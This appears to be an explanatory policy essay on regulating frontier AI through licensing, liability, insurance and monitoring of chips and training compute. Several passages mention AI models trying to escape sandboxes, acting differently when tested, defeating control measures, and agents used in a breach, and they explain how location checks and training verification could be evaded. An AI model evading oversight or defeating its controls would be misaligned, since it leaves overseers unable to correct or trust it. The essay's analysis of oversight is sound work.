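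Before release, the company submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments a company could use in such a case. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, which the company supports with evaluations run with the safeguards switched off. If the model could cause one, the company can argue that its controls would prevent it, and the regulator needs to see the results of skilled attackers' attempts to defeat those controls. If the model might also be able to defeat them, the company has to argue that the model wouldn't try, which nobody yet knows how to prove. As models become more capable and more dangerous, companies will have to move from the first argument towards the last, for which the evidence is weaker.

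The regulator can attach conditions when it approves the model. It might limit who can use the model, forbid publication of the weights, or require staff to stop an agent within 30 minutes of a serious alarm. Each condition needs a record that an inspector can check, such as a log of alarms and staff responses. The company might then release the model to a few hundred vetted customers. Before allowing a wider release, the regulator would want to know how often those customers got round the safeguards.

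After release, the company sends the regulator incident reports and figures on misuse. It also has to report changes to the model, which developers make constantly. The regulator would be overwhelmed if it reviewed every change, but if it reviewed none, the model in use would soon differ from the one it licensed. American medical device regulators deal with this by approving a plan for future changes in advance, and the company applies again only if it goes outside the plan. The licence should also expire, perhaps after a year, because new tools and techniques can make an old model more dangerous than it was when the regulator tested it. To renew the licence, the company would repeat the evaluations with the best current tools.

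### Medicines, aviation and nuclear power

Bengio's three comparisons differ in how regulators decide what is safe enough. In the United States, a drug company must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug in people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, the company needs "substantial evidence" from well-controlled trials that it works, and the agency must judge that the benefits outweigh the risks. This two-stage process is the closest match to Bengio's "safe to train and safe to deploy".

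Aviation regulators require that a failure that would destroy a large airliner be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, and that no single fault be able to cause it. American nuclear regulators license both the construction and the operation of a plant. Their benchmark is that a reactor's core should suffer serious damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation.

All these standards depend on knowledge that AI researchers lack. A trial of 3,000 patients is informative because the next patient's body works much like theirs. Engineers can estimate the chance that a valve will stick because thousands of similar valves have been in service for years. Nobody can calculate how often a frontier model will try to escape its sandbox, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

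The history of these industries is more encouraging for advocates of AI licensing. American officials issued their first certificates for aircraft designs in 1927, decades before anyone required a numerical probability of failure. Congress made drug companies show that new drugs were safe in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed more than 100 people, but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962. Regulators began with crude standards and improved them by studying failures. This is a good argument against delaying licensing until the science is ready, except for the worst harms. Investigators can use what they learn from a plane crash to make later planes safer, but after a loss of control over AI there may be no chance to apply the lessons.

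### China's filing scheme

China already runs something close to a licensing scheme for AI. Since August 2023, any company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A filing is formally a kind of notification in Chinese administrative law, but in practice officials examine the service and can withhold the filing number, and a company that launches without one risks being shut down. By the end of March 2025, officials had accepted filings for 346 services.

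Technical guidance from 2024, now a national standard, tells Chinese applicants what they have to prove. It lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

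But the risks on the list are mostly about what a model says, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, and privacy and commercial wrongs. A model could pass and still be able to break into a hospital's computers. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese equivalent of OpenAI's July test would need no filing. China's experience shows that a state can vet hundreds of AI services against a published standard, but it is little evidence of whether a state could vet them for catastrophic risk. Critics also often cite China as a warning. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that the Chinese government decides which AI products its citizens can have and what those products may say, and fears that Washington could end up doing the same.

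### American bills and an unpublished framework

Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, and two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. In March 2024, India's technology ministry told platforms to get permission before offering untested AI models, but it dropped the requirement within two weeks.

This year the American government ended up with a form of licensing, though it says it has none. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, appears to rule licensing out. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that, under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Just Security argues that Trump could not have created such a scheme anyway without an existing statute or a new act of Congress. The order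 instead sets up a voluntary review. National security agencies build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). The government then has up to 30 days to assess the model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

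Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to tell Anthropic by letter that it now needed export licences for two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers had found ways round their safeguards. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. The letter concerned access by foreigners, but Anthropic suspended the models entirely while it worked out how to comply (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Meanwhile, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted (Stratfor, 2026,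 *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*).

Two think tanks that rarely agree both describe the current system as mandatory in practice. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as, in effect, an involuntary preapproval regime. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework that officials completed in early August as "voluntary" in name only. The administration has not published that framework. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

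The June interventions were faster than most regulators manage and changed what two of the largest developers did, but they lacked a public standard. A company cannot prepare a safety case when the benchmark is classified and the framework is secret, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated two companies alike. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly criticises case-by-case interventions for leaving companies uncertain. A licensing statute would at least have to specify what an applicant must prove.

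In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without joining a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill falls just short of requiring a licence because developers would have to take part in the programme but would not have to pass its tests.

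A more recent Senate draft would go further by letting the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The Republican leader John Thune and his fellow Republican Ted Cruz were negotiating the bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. As of mid-September, the senators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

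A power to block is weaker than a licence in one important way, because it works only if officials act in time. If the regulator is too busy to look at a model, a licence requirement keeps it off the market, whereas the Senate draft, as reported, allows its release.

The draft would also override state AI laws. ARI and its allies urged the Senate to let the government rather than companies set binding standards, and to let states set stricter ones. The states have not chosen licensing either. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the laws of California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In the House, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan bill from June, would require an audit of the leading developers every six months and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State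 Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the bill within hours.

### The argument for licensing

The case for licensing depends on three claims: that some harm from frontier AI would be irreversible, so developers must get permission beforehand; that a regulator can tell a safe model from an unsafe one; and that the rule would reach the developers whose models could cause such harm.

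Few people dispute that an engineered pandemic or a lasting loss of control would be irreversible. Opponents of licensing reply that delay does harm too. A model that helps to find a drug or repair insecure software does no good while it waits for approval, and this summer's breaches, though alarming, did modest damage. The objection is strong against a broad scheme that makes thousands of firms wait. It is much weaker when only a handful of companies need a licence and the decision takes weeks, since even a slight reduction in the chance of a catastrophe justifies a month's delay. But the harm from delay grows quickly if reviews drag on, so the law would need to set a deadline for them.

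The claim that a regulator can recognise a safe model is the weakest of the three, because there is no agreed safety standard for frontier models. Supporters answer that the developer should bear the burden of proof and wait until it has persuaded the regulator. Drug approval works this way, but if nobody knows how to prove a model safe, the rule amounts to a ban. Some advocates would welcome a ban, but those who would not should start by basing licences on how developers behave. An inspector can already check whether a company secures its model weights, monitors every agent and stops a test when an alarm goes off, and OpenAI would have failed at least two of those checks in July.

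Even a competent regulator may not stay independent. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, after the US Federal Aviation Administration had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. AI regulators would be under more pressure to delegate, because AI companies employ most of the experts. Established firms may also gain from a licence that newcomers cannot afford. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published calls for regulation within five weeks, and critics of licensing see self-interest in this. They may be right, but training a frontier model already costs so much that a licence fee would make little difference to who can compete. A standard based on the current leaders' methods is a greater risk to newcomers, so the law should set the results a developer must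 achieve and let the developer choose how to achieve them.

Politicians can also misuse a licence. The James Madison Institute argues that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. This is plausible, because the government that demanded export licences for Anthropic's models was also in dispute with the company over limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Published criteria, written reasons and an appeal to a court would make such pressure harder to apply, and the Senate draft includes the appeal. American developers might still sue, arguing that requiring a licence to publish a model is an unconstitutional restraint on speech, which courts have not settled.

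Some developers are also outside the licence's reach. Stratfor warns that limits on American releases could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models abroad. Supporters of licensing can point out that China vets public AI services too, and that a country can require a licence of anyone who sells there, including foreign companies. Neither point addresses a foreign laboratory that trains a dangerous model and never applies to sell it.

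Open-weight models are even harder to license. Bengio has warned that users can strip out their safeguards, according to JBizNews' *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, and someone who does so at home won't apply for a licence. Realistically, the regulator can act only before the weights are published. It could decide separately whether to allow their release, and test the model with its safeguards removed and after further training on dangerous material. The European Commission treats anyone who modifies a model using more than about a third of its original training compute as the developer of a new model, but stripping out safeguards takes far less compute. Strict licensing of open weights would also hinder defenders who rely on them, as Hugging Face did in July.

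### Liability and insurance

Courts can control developers without officials having to predict harms or approve models in advance. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it, and it knows its own models better than any regulator does. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive will treat software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI system will be able to claim compensation without proving negligence. Only individuals can claim, however, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law.

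Liability works poorly for the largest harms because a developer can't pay more than it has, whatever a court orders. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, and a $1 billion safeguard would remove the risk. The expected damage is $2 billion, so the safeguard is worth buying. But if the developer has only $200 billion, its own expected loss is $200 million, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out. Victims must also trace the harm to a developer, which can take months, and courts can award damages for a mass killing only after it has happened.

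In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed, as a partial remedy, that courts award punitive damages when a company causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. The damages would reflect the risk the company ran, and would be imposed while it can still pay. The breach at Hugging Face looks like a case for this. But a jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, which is no easier than what a licensing authority would have to do.

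Bengio's compulsory insurance would also help, because an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to inspect companies, charge careless ones more and refuse the worst. American boiler insurers were sending out inspectors in the nineteenth century, before most states had boiler laws. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no losses from an AI catastrophe. In late 2025 several American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, which suggests that many would rather not cover even the smaller risks.

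The nuclear industry faced the same refusal in the 1950s, and Congress's solution is useful for judging the current dispute over liability shields. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of an American nuclear plant must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the owners contribute to a pool that brings the total to about $16 billion, and the industry owes nothing beyond it. Companies get this generous shield only if they hold a licence, buy the compulsory insurance and undergo regular inspection.

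AI companies could get protection from liability by doing much less. A bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025 would protect developers from many lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if they published certain documents about their models. Brakel opposes any such protection, and the Paris signatories left the matter open. A cap on liability is defensible if no insurer will cover the full risk and the public gets strict supervision in return. Without licensing, a cap would give developers less reason to be careful before any authority had the power to require it.

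## Monitoring the chips and computing power used for AI

A licence for training runs is of little use if a developer can carry out a large run in secret. But even a secret run would need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide, so some advocates of control want governments to track them. The United States has begun to set up ways of doing this, though its aim is to keep its best chips out of China.

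### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard version of the argument. Developers make a frontier model from data, algorithms and compute, and compute is the easiest of these to govern. It is detectable because the data centre for a large training run draws a great deal of power. It is excludable because a seller can withhold a chip, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once it is public. It is quantifiable because officials can count chips and calculate their computing capacity.

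Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A government that can influence these companies can therefore affect AI developers almost everywhere.

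Monitoring compute shows a regulator who could train a dangerous model and gives it a way to intervene. It does not provide a safety standard, because a count of chips does not show how a model will behave.

### From a model's size to a number of chips

Researchers estimate the compute of a training run with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the total number of operations, N is the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses to process each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. To predict the next token, the model does two operations for each parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights then takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

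For a model that uses 10^12 parameters per token and trains on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, the formula gives

C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Many current models contain far more parameters than they use for any one token, because they send each token through only a few specialised parts. Using the total parameter count in the formula would overestimate the compute several times over.

Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so it is reasonable to assume they average 40% of that speed. At that rate, one chip does about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take one chip almost 8,000 years, or about 29,000 chips 100 days. With their servers and cooling, 29,000 chips draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes.

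The table applies the same assumptions to legal thresholds and to three well-known models. Meta published the figure for its Llama model, and the figure for DeepSeek-V3 follows from the parameter and token counts that its Chinese developer reported. The research institute Epoch AI estimated the figure for xAI's Grok 4.

| Threshold or model | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
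| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 950 |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 2,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11,000 |
| Worked example above | 9 × 10^25 | 26,000 |
| California and New York threshold | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 |

### The thresholds in law

Legislators set both thresholds close to the size of the largest training runs of the time, rather than basing them on an experiment that found models to be dangerous above a certain amount of compute. President Joe Biden set a threshold of 10^26 operations in a 2023 executive order, when no known model had reached it, and California kept that number after Trump revoked the order. The European threshold was low enough to include GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

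The two laws also treat the compute threshold differently. In Europe, crossing it creates a presumption that a developer can contest, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute if it considers the model equally risky. California's threshold is fixed, but the state counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run.

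The leading American developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders cannot say for certain which 2026 models exceed each threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 almost certainly exceed the European threshold, which OpenAI passed in 2023, and they probably exceed California's. The EU's AI Office can ask developers for their training compute figures, but the public has no right to request them.

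Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler rightly argued in 2024 that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve closer examination. It suits this purpose because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and a small firm can tell at once that the law does not apply to it.

### Chip registers and export controls

A chip register would list every advanced AI chip with its owner and location. A regulator could use it to see which companies have enough hardware for a large training run, and to notice when chips go missing. No government has announced a complete register. Manufacturers know who first bought each chip, but that buyer may resell it or be acting for someone else. CSIS reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A register based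 on the seller's paperwork would have listed the front companies as the owners, so someone also has to check who controls the buyers.

Export controls can prevent a sale, but they reveal less about what happens after one. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China. An exporter applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and has to say who will receive the chips and for what purpose.

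American policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips and for the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). Four months later the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the scheme. In January 2026 BIS (2026) relaxed the rules for China by agreeing to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. Guidance later that year confirmed that exporters also need a licence to supply the foreign branches of Chinese companies (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered entities*, 2026).

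The government tightened the rules again on 19 November, when the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) took effect. The rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk of diversion, though it exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. It also formally abolishes most of the Biden scheme, including its category for model weights.

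Congress may go further. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make chips and give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls. These measures serve American strategy towards China, and would not stop an American company from buying 100,000 chips and training any model it likes.

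### Customer checks by cloud providers

AI developers can rent chips over the internet instead of buying them. For years this left a large gap in the export controls, because a Chinese company that could not legally import a chip could rent the same chip in Malaysia. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

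The November rule narrows the gap. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS (2026) presented this as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on physical shipments. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

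"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. In 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million units equal 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, the combined speed of 750 of the chips in the calculation above. A customer just below the limit would need about a year to reach the EU's threshold and more than ten years to reach California's. The limit is therefore strict enough to catch frontier training in a single data centre.

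Customers could try to split their work among several data centres. With 39 of them, each just below the limit, a company could complete a 10^26 run in about 100 days if the centres worked together efficiently. The rule covers this case by adding up the compute of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a unified whole. But if the customer rents from unrelated providers and does the linking itself, each provider may see only its own share of the total.

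To comply, a provider has to find out who its customers are and who owns them, but not what they are training. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report large training runs, but it did not finish the rule before the administration changed. A check designed for AI safety would also cover domestic customers, and anyone renting enough chips for a frontier training run would have to show that they had declared it.

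### Location checks on chips

A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. In the version that uses "pings", a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random message. The chip signs the message with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the round trip took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip must be no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip that replies this quickly to a server in Singapore cannot be in China, because Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, is some 2,000 kilometres away.

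A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make the signal go faster. The remaining way to cheat is to extract the secret key and put it in another device near the server, so the check depends on how well the key is protected. The check is also accurate only to about 20 miles at best, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

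On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software already covers more than 100,000 chips and infers their location from server data and signal delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites in person (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

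This improves on paperwork, but Nvidia has sold millions of AI chips and has given no date for the new requirement. The requirement also applies to customers who have reason to stay on good terms with the company, and smugglers won't install the software. The most useful signal may therefore be a chip that stops reporting, which an inspector would then go to look for.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make such checks a legal requirement. A House committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially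 infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that of course they could do it (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*). Nvidia did not confirm his account, but its announcement two weeks later makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

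By early December the bill was close to becoming law. Supporters had planned since July to attach it to the annual defence bill, together with the AI Overwatch and MATCH acts, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Sen. Banks's office, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the bill has a good chance of passing.

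How much the Act achieves will depend on its final wording. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* summarises the original Senate bill, which would require location verification built into the chips within 180 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows pings but also accepts a company's certification that it keeps its chips under secure control. According to Faisal, the version now before Congress would have the Commerce Department require location tracking "or inventory monitoring". An exporter might satisfy the inventory option by having someone count boxes occasionally, which would miss chips that leave between counts.

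### Declarations of training runs

In a declaration, a developer tells an authority that it is about to train a large model, or has done so, and how much compute the run takes. This tells the authority what the compute is for, which counting chips cannot reveal. Biden's order required such reports for training runs above 10^26 FLOP, as well as reports on very large computing clusters, but Trump revoked it. Europe's two-week notification duty is the main such requirement still in force. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a large run begins, so they can notify it while there is still time to ask questions.

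A developer that wants to hide a training run can leave it out of its declaration or understate its size. An inspector with a register of chips could compare the declaration with what the developer's hardware can do. For example, a company that owns 60,000 H100s could do about 2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. If it declared runs totaling a tenth of that, it would have to explain what the chips were doing the rest of the time. The explanation may be innocent, since companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments, but checking it requires evidence about the computation itself.

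### Hardware that can attest to what it computed

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips can already prove cryptographically that they are genuine and run approved internal software. A regulator would also want to verify which model a chip trained, on what data and for how long, without seeing the developer's secrets.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes how this might work, using six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices outside them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers deliberately overlap so that a cheat who defeats one still has to get past the others. The overlap matters most between rival states, because neither would trust a chip the other had designed.

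Hardware inside the chip could issue a workload certificate, a signed record of the computation it has done. A network tap outside the chip could copy some of the traffic between chips and store it securely. This traffic could help distinguish training from other uses, because tens of thousands of chips training one model exchange data constantly and in a regular pattern, whereas chips answering customers' questions exchange much less. Analogue sensors could measure the chips' electricity use and so reveal computation that the records omit.

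An inspector could then test the records by repeating part of the training. During training, developers save copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspector picks some intervals at random, starts from the saved copy, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. If a developer has falsified 1% of the intervals, an inspector who repeats 300 of them has about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified interval (1 − 0.99^300). In a run with 30,000 intervals, this would add only 1% to the computing required.

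The method has two weaknesses. First, identical calculations can give slightly different results on different chips, because the order of additions affects the rounding, and a cheat could try to hide changes to a model among these differences. In late 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues partly addressed this problem for models in use. They showed that a checker who knows the random numbers behind a model's choice of words can spot small changes to the model despite the rounding. Second, repeating the declared work cannot detect a run on chips that the inspector doesn't know exist, so this method needs a register as well.

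Most of this is still research. Nobody has tested a complete system against a state determined to defeat it, and Baker and colleagues list many components that engineers have yet to build. American law may eventually create demand for them. According to PolicyRisk, the Senate's original Chip Security Act would give officials a year to study tamper prevention and workload verification, and would let them require extra mechanisms within two years after that. On this timetable, the requirement might not take effect before 2030, and older chips without the mechanisms would stay in use for years.

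### When compute stops tracking ability

Compute is useful to regulators only as long as it correlates with what a model can do. Several technical trends weaken this correlation.

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months. At the eight-month rate, developers could match a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP by using 10^25 FLOP after about 27 months, and 4 × 10^24 after three years, which is below both legal thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 competed with the leading models of its day and was trained with a third of the compute specified in the EU's threshold.

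A regulator could lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, but would then have to supervise more and more companies. Whether the threshold remains useful depends on the purpose of control. The leading AI companies also benefit from better algorithms, and they have the most chips, so the most capable models will probably continue to come from the largest training runs. Regulators can therefore still use compute to identify those models. But a compute threshold is poorly suited to stopping the spread of a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, because developers need less and less compute to train a model that has it.

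Training can also be spread over many sites. The chips in a training run normally exchange results after every step, so they have to be in one building or in a few with very fast connections. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced a method in which groups of chips work independently for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. By the formula, the run took 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/1,700 of California's threshold. Nobody has shown publicly that the method works as well for a frontier model. If it does, it would make a large run harder to detect from satellite images or electricity bills. A register of chips would be less affected, because the developer would need at least as many chips wherever it put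 them.

Reinforcement learning and long reasoning pose a more serious problem for the thresholds. When a model attempts a task during reinforcement learning, it uses about 2N operations per token. The formula 6ND leaves these operations out if the developer discards the attempt instead of training on it. The computers that generate attempts can be far apart, because they need only occasional weight updates. The laws count reinforcement learning towards the total, but a regulator would find it harder to verify than a single long run.

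Neither threshold covers compute used after training. A model often does better when it has more time to reason, and a developer can run many copies at once. Suppose the 29,000 chips in the earlier example switch to running a model that uses 10^12 parameters per token. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, but even at 10% of their peak speed, they would produce about 1.4 million tokens per second. That is enough for nearly 50,000 agents to work at once, each writing 30 tokens per second. For comparison, METR counted about 700 agents in the attack on Hugging Face. A limit on training compute would not restrict how many agents a developer runs, so regulators should also monitor who has the capacity to run them at this scale.

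Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the output of a stronger one, most directly breaks the link between training compute and ability. A student model with 30 billion parameters that learns from a trillion tokens of its teacher's output takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1/500 of California's threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how little compute a narrower version can take when it used about 800,000 examples to pass on much of its R1 model's reasoning skill to several much smaller models. The student rarely surpasses its teacher, so someone still has to train the teacher with a great deal of compute. Controlling chips can therefore delay the spread of an ability, but the delay may be short once others can freely query the strong model or download its weights.

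### Smuggled chips

Export controls have not kept Nvidia's advanced chips out of China. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that the chips had been smuggled into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. Senators from both parties also pressed him about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

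In March, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 60,000 chips, twice as many as a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations requires. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000, but the wide range shows that little was known about where the chips were.

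Smuggled chips don't all end up in one place, and their buyers get no support from the manufacturer. Still, a control that misses enough hardware for several frontier runs fails the test of reach. Location checks would help with future sales, and in May the Senate passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report smuggling, according to Sen. Warner's office (2026). Neither measure covers chips that China makes for itself, and every restriction on American chips gives Chinese buyers another reason to switch to those.

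### Objections on privacy, cost and surveillance

Monitoring limited to frontier-scale training would pose little threat to individual privacy, though some people object that the state has no business knowing what citizens compute. Someone with a powerful graphics card at home would have to run it for thousands of years to reach any threshold, and a rule for clusters of a thousand chips or more would affect companies, universities and governments but hardly any individuals. A ping reveals only a chip's approximate location. The objection is stronger against cloud checks, because providers hold their customers' data, and against workload monitoring, which could expose medical records or a company's plans. An authority could reduce these risks by checking only the amount and type of computation and by keeping sensitive records on the developer's premises.

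Monitoring chips is cheap compared with the trade restrictions that accompany it, though the two costs are easy to confuse. Nvidia gives its tracking software away. Tighter export bans, however, would hurt both Nvidia and ASML. According to Faisal, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China last quarter, and ASML expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year. Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that tracking would increase sales, since officials could allow exports to Malaysia or Indonesia with less fear that the chips would move on to China. This is plausible, although the November rule added licence requirements for both countries in the same month that Nvidia announced its tracking plan.

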